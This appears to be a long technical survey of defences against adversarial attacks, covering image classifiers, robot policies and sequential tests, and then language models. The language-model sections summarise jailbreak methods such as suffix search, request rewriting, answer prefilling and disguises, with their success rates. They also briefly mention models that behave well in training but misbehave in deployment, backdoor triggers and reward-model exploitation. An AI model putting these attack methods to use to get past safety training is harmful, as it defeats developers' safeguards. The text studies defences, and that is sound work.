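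Ordinary adversarial training protects against fixed changes. It nearly triples the budget that the attacker needs, but lowers accuracy by about four points. Training on changes shared between pictures reduces this loss, but the advantage shrinks as the networks become more robust. A gap of one or two levels may be chance. In one series of runs, raising the training budget from 14 to 18 lowered the measured robustness from 61.3 to 55.8. The most robust network in the table was trained on a separate change for each picture, though its accuracy is probably too low for most uses.

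The accuracy advantage of training on shared changes was clearer on larger photographs from 200 categories, where the ordinary network had 77.6% accuracy. The attacker needed a budget of 28.9 levels to mislead the network trained by either method. On unmodified pictures, the network trained on separate changes had 66.7% accuracy, and the one trained on shared changes had 70.0%.

Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Here the attacker tried to make the network output the labels of a completely different scene. The two trained networks did about equally well on unmodified pictures, but their robustness differed:

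| Training | Budget needed with one fixed change | Budget needed with a change per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Separate changes | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared changes | 111.7 | 5.9 |

These budgets are upper limits, because a better search might succeed with a smaller one. Still, each network is clearly better against the attack it was trained against, like R and S in the invented table. A possible reason, suggested by Mummadi and colleagues, is that an attacker who sees the picture can erase details such as the edge of a windowsill, while one who must fix the change in advance can only add patterns, because they don't know where the edges will be. Training on shared changes therefore mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns.

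### Certificates and repairs for fixed changes

Accuracy can drop further when the defender wants a proof of robustness. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack algorithm finds. A common method tracks the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take if every colour value varied freely within the budget. The resulting bound overestimates the damage, and networks trained on it tend to lose accuracy on unmodified pictures.

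*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) reduces this cost by using the fact that a fixed change matters only if it fools the model on many pictures. Suppose the most damaging fixed change fools the model on $\kappa$ pictures. Now let an attacker choose a change separately for each picture, but only from changes that fool the model on at least $k$ pictures. If $k\le\kappa$, the attacker can still choose the most damaging fixed change, so the damage this attacker does is an upper bound on the damage from any fixed change. Raising $k$ toward $\kappa$ leaves the attacker fewer changes to choose from and tightens the bound.

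Nobody can compute $\kappa$ in practice, so Xu and Singh use $k=2$. If even the worst fixed change fools fewer than two pictures, there is little left to defend against. They simplify further by training the network on each picture with only the changes that an attack finds for the other pictures in its batch. They draw a small box around each change and bound the loss inside it. The boxes don't cover every possible change, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verification method still has to check the finished network.

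Accuracy on unmodified pictures improved by up to 10.3% compared with earlier certified training. Certified accuracy against universal perturbations was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier adversarial training against such perturbations. Verification may fail on a robust network, as it did for the adversarially trained networks in Croce and Hein's experiments, so the 1.51% doesn't mean that universal perturbations fool the older networks on 98% of pictures.

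Some defenders receive a finished network and can't afford to retrain it from scratch. For them, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, propose a repair that needs at most 5% of the training data and never computes a universal perturbation. They noticed that when they added one to a picture, a few units dominated the deeper layers of the network. To measure this, they convert the activations $a_i$ in a layer into positive shares $p_i$ that sum to 1, and compute the entropy

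$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which is low when a few units have most of the total. The repair searches for a small change to each picture that lowers this entropy, then trains the network to give the correct label anyway.

In tests on seven networks against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label, the repair cut the attackers' success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% on average. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by an average of two points and took an average of 19 minutes. But an attack that fails to produce its chosen label can still make the network misclassify the picture. For one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the success rate fell to 7.7%, yet accuracy was only 43% under attack, compared with about 66% without it. Lowering the loss on low-entropy pictures also does not guarantee a limit on either $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ or $\rho_{\text{adv}}$,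 so the evidence for the method is only as strong as the attacks used to test it.

### Keeping several policies

All these defenders commit to one network before they know which attack will come, but an agent that acts repeatedly can adjust its defence as it goes. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated walking robots when an attacker falsifies their sensor readings within a set limit. The usual defence trains one policy for the worst attacker and uses it unchanged. Liu and colleagues instead train a small set of policies and let the robot choose among them according to the rewards it earns.

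A policy belongs in the set only if it is not dominated. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others earns at least as much reward under every attacker. Suppose a defence T loses 0.55 to the strong attack and 0.3 to the weak one. Neither R nor S is better than T under both attacks, but a defender who chooses between R and S by coin toss loses 0.5 and 0.225 on average. T is therefore dominated and can be removed, while R and S stay.

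To build the set, Liu and colleagues look for the largest gap in it. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the reward of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$. Given policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, the search for the next one solves

$$\max_{\pi,\nu}\Big[J(\pi,\nu)-\max_{i\le k}J(\pi_i,\nu)\Big].$$

This attacker looks for a situation in which a new policy would do much better than any policy in the set, rather than trying to minimise the reward. In practice the algorithm alternates between adjusting the attacker to widen the gap and training the new policy against that attacker. With R, S and T, the search would start with S (the best result under any attack), add R because it loses 0.2 less than S under the strong attack, and then stop because T improves on neither. If the search is exact and stops when the gap is at most $g$, the set contains, for every attacker, a policy within $g$ of the best possible.

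During deployment, the robot starts with equal weights on all the policies. For each episode it draws a policy at random according to the weights, records the reward, and raises the weights of policies that have done well. It divides each reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that it doesn't undervalue the ones it rarely tries. With $K$ policies and $H$ steps per episode, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, the average regret after $T$ episodes, compared with the best single policy in the set, is at most

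$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible reward, and reducing it to 1% would take about 320,000 episodes. The robots learned faster in the experiments, finding the best policy within 800 episodes.

The table gives average rewards under no attack, random errors in the readings, and PA-AD, which was the strongest attack available to Liu and colleagues. The first number in each cell is the best result among three policies trained for the worst case, and the second is the result for the set of five policies:

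| Robot | No attack | Random errors | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 / 3652 | 3633 / 3653 | 2579 / 2896 |
| Walker2d | 4178 / 6319 | 4244 / 6309 | 2722 / 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6289 / 7095 | 6215 / 6297 | 4269 / 4411 |
| Ant | 5596 / 5769 | 5558 / 5630 | 3164 / 4312 |

The set did better in all but one of the comparisons using two other attacks of intermediate strength. The exception was one attack on HalfCheetah, where the set scored 5089 instead of 5365.

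This experiment shows that the new method trains better policies, but it doesn't show how much reward a true worst-case optimum would give up under weak attacks. For three of the four robots, the relative improvement was larger under PA-AD than under no attack. If the older policies had been the best against the strongest attack, the new method should have improved little on them under PA-AD. Liu and colleagues suspect that the older methods often get stuck at a poor solution, and the results of repeated training support this. Across 21 runs of the best older method, Walker2d's median reward under PA-AD was 2722, but the best run reached 4239. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best run of that method beat the best run of the new one. Some medians for the new method differ between two of the paper's tables, apparently through a copying error, so the comparison of runs is somewhat uncertain.

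Choosing between policies doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues let the robot choose among the three older policies in the same way, it scored 3158 on Walker2d under PA-AD, far below the new method's 5803. The new method takes about twice as long to train, though three policies were enough to beat the older ones.

In theory, the set of policies may have to be enormous. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states in which the attacker can swap the readings at each step or leave them alone. Over $H$ steps there are $2^H$ patterns of swaps, which is more than a million for 20 steps. Any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short by at least a quarter of one step's reward against some attacker. That is only 1.25% of the total reward for 20 steps, so a defender might accept it. They also prove that no algorithm can always compete efficiently with every possible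 policy, because an attacker who replaces all readings with the same uninformative one can force the agent to search through $2^H$ sequences of actions. Small falsifications of a robot's sensor readings may not allow such extreme cases, but Liu and colleagues leave this question open.

### Tests that speed up on easier cases

The test built from a least favourable pair is designed for the hardest case and can be slow in easier ones. In *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) look for a test that speeds up automatically in easier cases.

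Suppose a machine sorts items into four categories. The null hypothesis is that the true proportions are close to 25% each, meaning that the probability of any category or group of categories is within 5 percentage points of what equal proportions would give. An inspector watches the items one at a time and stops only to reject the hypothesis. Her test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis, starting with one unit of money. After each item, she multiplies her money by a factor that depends on the item's category. She chooses the factors so that her expected gain is zero or negative under every distribution the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that her money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so she can reject the hypothesis when it does.

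To use a least favourable pair, she also has to specify an alternative. In the simulation by Saha and Ramdas, the alternative contains all distributions within 5 percentage points of 37/13/25/25, and the true one is 37/8/30/25. Their formulas give these factors:

| Category | Null centre | True share | Factor, least favourable pair | Best factor if she knew the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
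| 1 | 25% | 37% | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bets from the least favourable pair are small because they must work for a much smaller deviation, and they don't take category 3 into account. The best factors are the true shares divided by 25%, clipped at both ends (1.48 becomes 1.23, and 0.32 becomes 0.40). Clipping keeps the expected gain at or below zero for every distribution in the null hypothesis.

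The inspector doesn't know the true shares, so Saha and Ramdas have her estimate them from the items she has already seen, adding one to each count, and use the clipped factors for that estimate. Over 10,000 simulations, she needed 98.1 items on average, compared with 195.3 using the least favourable pair and 52.7 if she had known the true shares. She also no longer has to specify an alternative.

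The test keeps its full protection against false alarms however bad the estimate is, because its factors are safe for every distribution in the null hypothesis. Saha and Ramdas prove this for independent items from one distribution. Their earlier tests also allowed the contamination to depend on past items. The same argument seems to cover that case, because it needs only that each item's distribution, given the past, satisfies the null hypothesis.

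What the inspector can lose is speed in the hardest case. With $d$ categories and $n$ items, the logarithm of her money is on average at most

$$\log\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}$$

below what she would have had with the best factors. This grows slowly, so in the long run she learns at the best possible rate for whatever distribution is true. Early on it can matter a lot. If the truth were the least favourable alternative, 32/18/25/25, the fixed test would need roughly 1,800 items. By then the bound allows a learning cost of up to 20.7, while reaching 20 units of money takes a logarithm of only 3.0. The actual cost is probably much smaller, but the simulation doesn't include this case.

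The bound is also less useful when the truth is barely outside the null hypothesis, so Saha and Ramdas design another betting scheme for such cases. The inspector can put half her money on each scheme, which lowers the logarithm of her total by at most $\log 2$ compared with using either scheme alone.

### Will the attacker stay weak?

Those who favour the worst-case choice answer most of this by arguing that an attacker who can choose will use the strong attack. The earlier calculation made S the better defence when the probability of the strong attack is below 5/9, but it treated that probability as fixed. An attacker who learns that the defender has picked S can raise the damage from 0.1 to 0.6 by launching the strong attack, so the probability rises to one.

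So it matters why the attack is weak. Someone who puts a sticker on a camera can't redesign it for each picture, and this limit remains whatever the defender does. Liu and colleagues similarly expect weak attacks on robots, because the attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors and the best attack is hard to compute. But limits like these can disappear. An attacker who gains access to the camera's data feed can change each picture separately, and the street-scene network trained on shared changes then withstands only about half the budget that the other street-scene network does.

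An agent can avoid some of this cost by keeping several policies. Its regret bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including one that starts weak and turns strong. R's average loss over any such sequence is at most 0.4, so if R is in the set, the agent's average loss is at most 0.4 plus its average regret. Over many episodes, the agent therefore keeps almost all of the worst-case guarantee and still benefits when attacks are weak. Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows that the agent will adapt. If this attacker must commit to one attack, it has to find one that works against every policy in the set.

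However, the guarantee covers only the average. An attacker can stay weak until the agent relies on S and then strike, and the agent loses 0.6 per episode until it switches. A robot that earns less for a few hundred episodes can make up for it later. But if a single failure is irreversible, later episodes can't make up for it, so the defender has good reason to choose R from the start.

The reply is weaker in the inspector's case. Saha and Ramdas accept that the worst-case criterion is compelling when the hardest alternative is what matters most. But when a machine drifts out of adjustment, nobody is choosing the deviation to be hard to detect. The inspector has reason to expect the least favourable alternative, and to prefer the fixed test, only if someone tampers with the machine and keeps the deviation as small as possible.

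## Does resisting perturbations inside a language model cover attacks written in text?

Some chatbot users write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. A user can type almost anything, so the developer can't search all possible texts for the most damaging one. It is much easier to search for damaging changes to the numbers inside the model, because these numbers can change gradually and an attack algorithm can follow the gradient. Several groups have therefore trained models to withstand such changes, hoping that the models will then withstand jailbreaks too.

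A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The layers of the network turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Let $f$ stand for the layers up to some point and $g$ for the rest, so that a text $x$ produces the activations $f(x)$ and the output $g(f(x))$. An attacker who types $x'$ can produce only the activations $f(x')$. An attacker who sets the activations $h$ directly can choose those or any others, so

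$$\max_{x'}\ L\big(g(f(x'))\big)\ \le\ \max_{h}\ L\big(g(h)\big).$$

This is the earlier argument that an attacker with a larger set of attacks does at least as well as one with a smaller set when both search perfectly. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out that some activations can't be produced by any real input, so the set of internal attacks is larger than the set of text attacks.

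An attacker who changes a model's activations can reproduce every text attack only under two conditions. First, the attacker must be able to insert lists of numbers as well as change them, because a longer text has more tokens. Second, the changes must affect every layer, because a typical chatbot uses the prompt's activations at every layer while it writes its answer. Unlimited changes to the embeddings can do this, because the model computes all the later layers from them. An attacker who changes only the eighth layer can't reproduce the full effect of a different prompt, even with unlimited changes, because the lower layers stay as they were.

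### How latent adversarial training works

The idea comes from work on a different problem, that a model might behave well in training because it can tell training from real use, and then misbehave once people rely on it. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that triggers the bad behaviour, which may be impractical to find. Relaxed adversarial training is a broader proposal that also uses other evidence that the model could behave badly, such as a distribution of inputs on which it would.

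In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a version with two players, the Agent (the model in training) and the Surgeon (its adversary). The Agent processes an input, and the Surgeon searches for a change to the Agent's activations that makes the output as bad as possible. The developer then adjusts the Agent to do better under that change, and the process repeats. Suppose the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. No text attacker could find this solution, but the Surgeon only needs to find the activations that trigger the misbehavior.

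The Surgeon can't have complete freedom, however. It could make any model output any word by changing the last layer, so every model would have the same worst-case loss and training could not lower it. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. These limits make the training useful but remove the guarantee, because the Surgeon may no longer be able to produce the activations that a jailbreak does.

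In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the desired output for input $x_i$. This is ordinary adversarial training with the change $\delta_i$ moved from the input to the activations. The attacker only tries to make the desired output less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the attacker a specific goal instead. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and one update goes like this:

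1. Run the model on the request and record the activations at four layers.
2. Use PGD to find changes to these activations that make the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. After each step, shrink any change that exceeds its layer's limit.
3. Hold the changes fixed, and adjust the parameters to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations too, or penalise the model for departing from its original answers to them, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

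Embedding-space adversarial training follows the same steps but changes the embeddings instead of deeper activations. Both methods take much less computation than searching for attacks written in text. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which trained on attacks found by such a search, used over 700 times as many passes through the network as theirs.

### Does a different word fit inside the radius?

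Suppose that replacing "big" with "large" moves an embedding by 0.3 and replacing it with "Tuesday" moves it by 1.2 (invented distances), and that the training radius is 0.5. If the limit applies to each token separately, the attack set covers any number of replacements like the first one and none like the second. If it applies to the straight-line length of the whole change, it covers two replacements like the first (0.42) but not three (0.52). In general, a text $x'$ lies in the attack set only if

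$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

and a model that withstands every change within the radius may still fail on a text outside it.

Developers usually choose $\varepsilon$ based on how well the trained model performs. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits for each experiment. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used the radius with the lowest loss on ordinary held-out data as their medium setting. Neither procedure ensures that the radius is large enough to cover the change from swapping one word for another. Casper and colleagues also clip each changed activation to the range of values in the current batch. This prevents the attacker from using meaningless activations, but it also excludes any text that produces an activation above that range, whatever the radius.

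Measuring the radius in tokens avoids the problem. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call a model robust in the worst case if no attack within a stated neighbourhood succeeds, and they measure that neighbourhood by how many tokens the attacker may replace. They obtain guarantees for safety detectors, models that flag harmful prompts, by averaging a detector's decisions over randomly altered copies of the prompt.

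A simplified version of the argument shows why this works. Suppose the defender hides each token with probability 80%. If two prompts differ in three tokens, all three are hidden with probability $0.8^3=51.2\%$, and the detector then can't tell the prompts apart. A detector that flags every partly hidden copy of the first prompt must therefore flag at least 51.2% of the copies of the second, which is a majority. If the prompts differ in four tokens, the guarantee falls to 41%, so the majority vote might not flag the second prompt.

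Chen and colleagues use a tighter argument and a different way of altering the copies to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against 2.02 replaced tokens on average. When the attacker may change only tokens in a region at the end of the prompt, they certify a detector based on Llama-3-8B against 6.41. These guarantees hold however far a replacement token is from the original in the embedding space. But two or six tokens are few compared with real attacks. The attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) append 10 or 25.

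### Inserted text, paraphrases and conversations

Perturbing existing embeddings never changes the number of tokens, so text with an extra sentence is outside the attack set at any radius. The developer could add blank positions for the attacker to fill, but these would cover only insertions at those positions. Adding a sentence at the start of a prompt shifts every later word, so a position-by-position comparison shows large changes throughout, even though all the original words remain.

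A paraphrase may change most of the tokens in a request and their order. Some paraphrases may still produce similar activations in deeper layers, if those layers represent meaning more than wording. But if a model has really learned to refuse a request under every change within the radius, any paraphrase that still gets an answer must change the activations by more than that. These are the paraphrases that matter most to the defender.

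In a conversation, the attacker can choose each message after reading the model's previous answer. By the final message, the model's earlier answers are also part of its input. A small neighbourhood around a single request doesn't contain the whole conversation, though a long enough list of unrestricted embeddings could represent it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, list such conversations among the successful attacks that are hard to find automatically.

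No perturbation radius suits text attacks on language models as well as a pixel limit suits images. A small pixel limit keeps a picture of a cat recognisable as a cat, so the correct label stays the same. But a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to any particular text.

### Tests against other attacks

Training can still help against texts outside the attack set if the model learns something general from it. The first results were encouraging for images and modest for text. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 types of attack that it hadn't trained on. Training on changed activations improved the trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack 68% more than training on changed pictures did. They also trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured. On misleading examples written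 by people, changing activations was only 1.1% better than changing embeddings. In some settings, training with either method made a language model respond more readily to a secret trigger planted in its earlier training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested chatbots against text attacks. These are their success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for each trained model:

| Attack | Original model | Trained to refuse | Also trained on embedding and activation changes |
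|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for a suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Suffix search with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined training roughly halved the success rate of the attack that writes the start of the model's answer, even though training changed only the activations of the prompt. So some robustness extends beyond the attack set. But this was still the most successful attack after training. A language model judged the answers, and after checking some by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false alarms. But they also found jailbreaks by hand that the automated attacks had missed.

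The 2026 study by Tamber and colleagues examines transfer between attacks more systematically, and avoids judging harmfulness by studying models that score texts. One of these is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. In most of the attacks, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if it comes first. When the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence, the passage is a relevant one, and the attack succeeds if its score rises at all. The table shows how many rounds of editing the attacker needed on average (a failure counts as 512), and how often inserted text succeeded:

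| Reranker trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Unrelated sentence inserted | Search query inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 122 | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Word swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding changes | 168 | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

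("All" includes training on simple edits, such as deleted letters and swapped words.)

Training on embedding changes slowed word-swap attacks but barely reduced their success rate, from 97.9% against the untrained reranker to 97.6%. The radius test would suggest this result, because an attacker with up to 512 rounds can leave any small neighbourhood of the original passage.

Training the reranker on embedding changes or word swaps did not prepare it for inserted text. Embedding training did help a retriever, which finds candidate passages in a large collection. It cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to 28.2%, and stronger training helped more. Stronger embedding training did not consistently help a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, resist inserted text. But training the reward model on inserted text made word swaps harder, raising the average from 94 rounds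 to 142, compared with 123 after embedding training. Inserted text doesn't include word swaps, so robustness can sometimes transfer to attacks that the training attacks don't include.

The combined training also helped against an attack that nobody had designed. Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained some chatbots with an ordinary reward model and others with a reward model that had received the combined training. In one comparison, another language model preferred the answers from the chatbot trained with the second reward model 46.3% of the time and those from the other chatbot 42.6% of the time, with ties in the rest.

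### Giving the hardest examples more weight

Another way to strengthen embedding training is to concentrate on the prompts where the model does worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let a second adversary change the weights of the training examples, as long as the new weights stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal ones. The best weights for this adversary are proportional to

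$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{loss}}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the hardest examples. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, they get 12% and 88% of the weight at $\tau=1$, and 45% and 55% at $\tau=10$. The algorithm adjusts $\tau$ during training.

The search for embedding changes stays the same, so the method gives some examples more weight but doesn't add any new kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 40 harmful requests. These are the success rates of an automated suffix search:

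| Model | No added defence | Embedding training | Embedding training with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5% | 32.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

For Mistral-7B, successful attacks fell from 13 of 40 to 7. For the two Llama models, embedding training alone gave no protection against this attack, though human-written jailbreaks succeeded at most 2.5% of the time against each of the four embedding-trained models. With so few requests, differences of two or three successes may be due to chance. Training runs also seem to vary a lot. The suffix search succeeded 2.5% of the time against a published version of Llama-3-8B trained with the same embedding method, but 22.5% of the time against the retrained one.

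A variant that adjusts $\tau$ more gradually reduced the success rate of every attack on Llama-3-8B to 0%, but the resulting model passed only 65% of the tests with harmless questions. A developer who looked only at the attack results would have picked this variant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving known attacks more weight doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

As with the malware detectors, a suffix that gets through may have been outside the attack set, or the training search may have missed it. To find out which, the developer can give the training prompts blank positions for a suffix, then measure how far the successful suffix moves the embeddings from those blanks. If the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, the suffix was outside the set.

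### Does training on the strongest text attack work better?

A developer with enough computing power can train on text attacks directly. Howe and colleagues did this for classifiers, including spam filters with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the filters against an attack that uses gradients to search for a 10-token suffix, then tested them against a weaker attack that builds a 25-token suffix without gradients. Robustness to the first attack carried over to the second at every model size. Neither attack set contains the other, because the suffixes differ in length, so here the more damaging attack was the better one to train on.

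Transfer in the other direction was poor. Training on random suffixes reduced the success rate of the gradient-guided search from over 95% to under 75% for small models, and the reduction was smaller for large models.

Moving the attack text within the message also made the defense less effective. When the attacker inserted it nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, no model was reliably robust, though this test used only one training run. The attacker still had 10 tokens and the same search algorithm, so a developer who ranked attacks by either would not have expected a difference.

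The strongest attack may also depend on the model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran three types of attack for up to ten steps each on Qwen3-4B and on a version with additional safety training. They recorded both the success rate and the average computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Computation, original | Computation, safety-trained |
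|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided suffix search | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Prepared templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Rewriting had the highest success rate on the original model, and templates had the highest on the safety-trained one. Both gaps are well outside the confidence intervals. The additional training also made the suffix search more successful, so a developer who had tested only rewriting would have missed a new weakness. Templates reached 50% success most cheaply on both models. On the original one, the strongest attack therefore depends on whether the attacker is short of attempts or of computing power. (Ten steps may be too few for the suffix search, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128.)

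### A theorem about the best-response attacker

If no actual attack is always the strongest, one can still define an ideal attacker who always picks the best option available. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, prove that such an attacker does at least as well as any attack that optimises its prompts, within their model. The attacker has an intent $i$ and hides it with a disguise $s$ from a fixed list, such as a story or a rare language, or with a combination of several. The defence catches this combination with probability $a_{i,s}$. The best-response attacker knows these probabilities and picks the disguise with the lowest one. Any other attacker picks disguises with some probabilities $q(s)$, and

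$$\sum_s q(s)\,a_{i,s}\ \ge\ \min_s a_{i,s},$$

because an average is never below the minimum. For example, suppose the defence catches three disguises 90%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best-response attacker succeeds 40% of the time. An optimiser that picks them with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% succeeds 31% of the time.

The inequality holds for every defence because the attacker chooses again whenever the probabilities change. The best-response attacker is therefore a greatest attack, but only among attackers who use the same list. The theorem doesn't cover a program that invents a new disguise or a real attacker who has to guess the probabilities.

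The theorem can also leave the defender with a large task. Suppose there are 100 disguises, all attackers have the same intent, and the defender has 20 units of effort, each enough to catch one disguise every time. If effort on one disguise doesn't help against the others, the best the defender can do is spread it evenly and catch 20% of attacks. If the attacker combines two disguises, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and enough effort to cover 20 of them catches about 0.4% of attacks. Planning for one attacker instead of many doesn't reduce the work here, because that attacker can use every disguise.

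Training on a strong attack is attractive only if the effort does carry over. In a more realistic version of their model, Wu and colleagues let effort on disguise $t$ help against disguise $s$ by a factor $T_{t\to s}$, and assume that

$$\sum_t T_{t\to s}\le L\quad\text{for every } s.$$

As printed, the condition doesn't rule out "defend once, cover everything", though they say it does. It limits how much help each disguise receives from all the others together, but not how many disguises a single effort can help with. If effort on the first disguise carried over fully to every other, one unit would catch everything, and the condition would still hold for, say, $L=2$. To exclude this, they would have to limit the sum over $s$ instead.

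They also propose misleading the attacker. If the defender can make one well-guarded disguise look like the weakest, a single unit of effort there catches every attacker who falls for it, but only while the deception lasts. However, an attacker who always uses some other disguise succeeds every time. This simple attacker does better than one who tries to respond optimally but is deceived. The theorem would rule this out if the deceived attacker knew the true probabilities.

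### When nobody agrees on what counts as success

In the theorem, an attacker scores one point whenever the defence fails to reject the request, however useful the answer is. Suppose one disguise gets past the defence 60% of the time but garbles the request so badly that only one in ten of the resulting answers is useful. Another gets past 40% of the time, and nine in ten of its answers are useful. The best-response attacker picks the first disguise and gets a useful answer 6% of the time, while the second would give one 36% of the time. Wu and colleagues also consider answers that become less useful as the attacker combines more disguises, but they assume that all combinations of the same size produce equally useful answers.

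For image classifiers, the loss can simply count wrong labels. As Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Here are invented results for 100 requests:

| Definition of success | Attack A | Attack B |
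|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't refuse | 80 | 50 |
| The answer would help someone cause harm | 10 | 40 |

Attack A is stronger by the first definition and Attack B by the second. To choose which one to train on, the developer has to decide which outcome matters. People can reasonably disagree about that, and a better search or more data wouldn't settle it. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied. The output is harmful by some definitions, but the user already had the text.

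The choice of judge can also favour particular defences. If a developer blocks every answer that a judge flags as harmful, and then tests the system with the same judge, the measured success rate is zero for every attack, although some attacks may still produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't flag.

Scoring models don't fully avoid the difficulty. In the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, word swaps succeeded against the embedding-trained reranker 97.6% of the time, and inserted sentences 20.1% of the time. The higher rate doesn't show that word swaps are the stronger attack, because a word swap had to bring an irrelevant passage to the top, while an inserted sentence only had to raise a relevant passage's score.

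A guarantee can transfer even when the definitions of failure differ. If every harmful answer is also a non-refusal, then a model that fails to refuse at most 5% of attacks gives harmful answers to at most 5%. The developer can then train against non-refusals without settling which answers count as harmful. The guarantee doesn't transfer if the model can write a refusal and then answer anyway. A model that refuses nearly everything would also pass the test.
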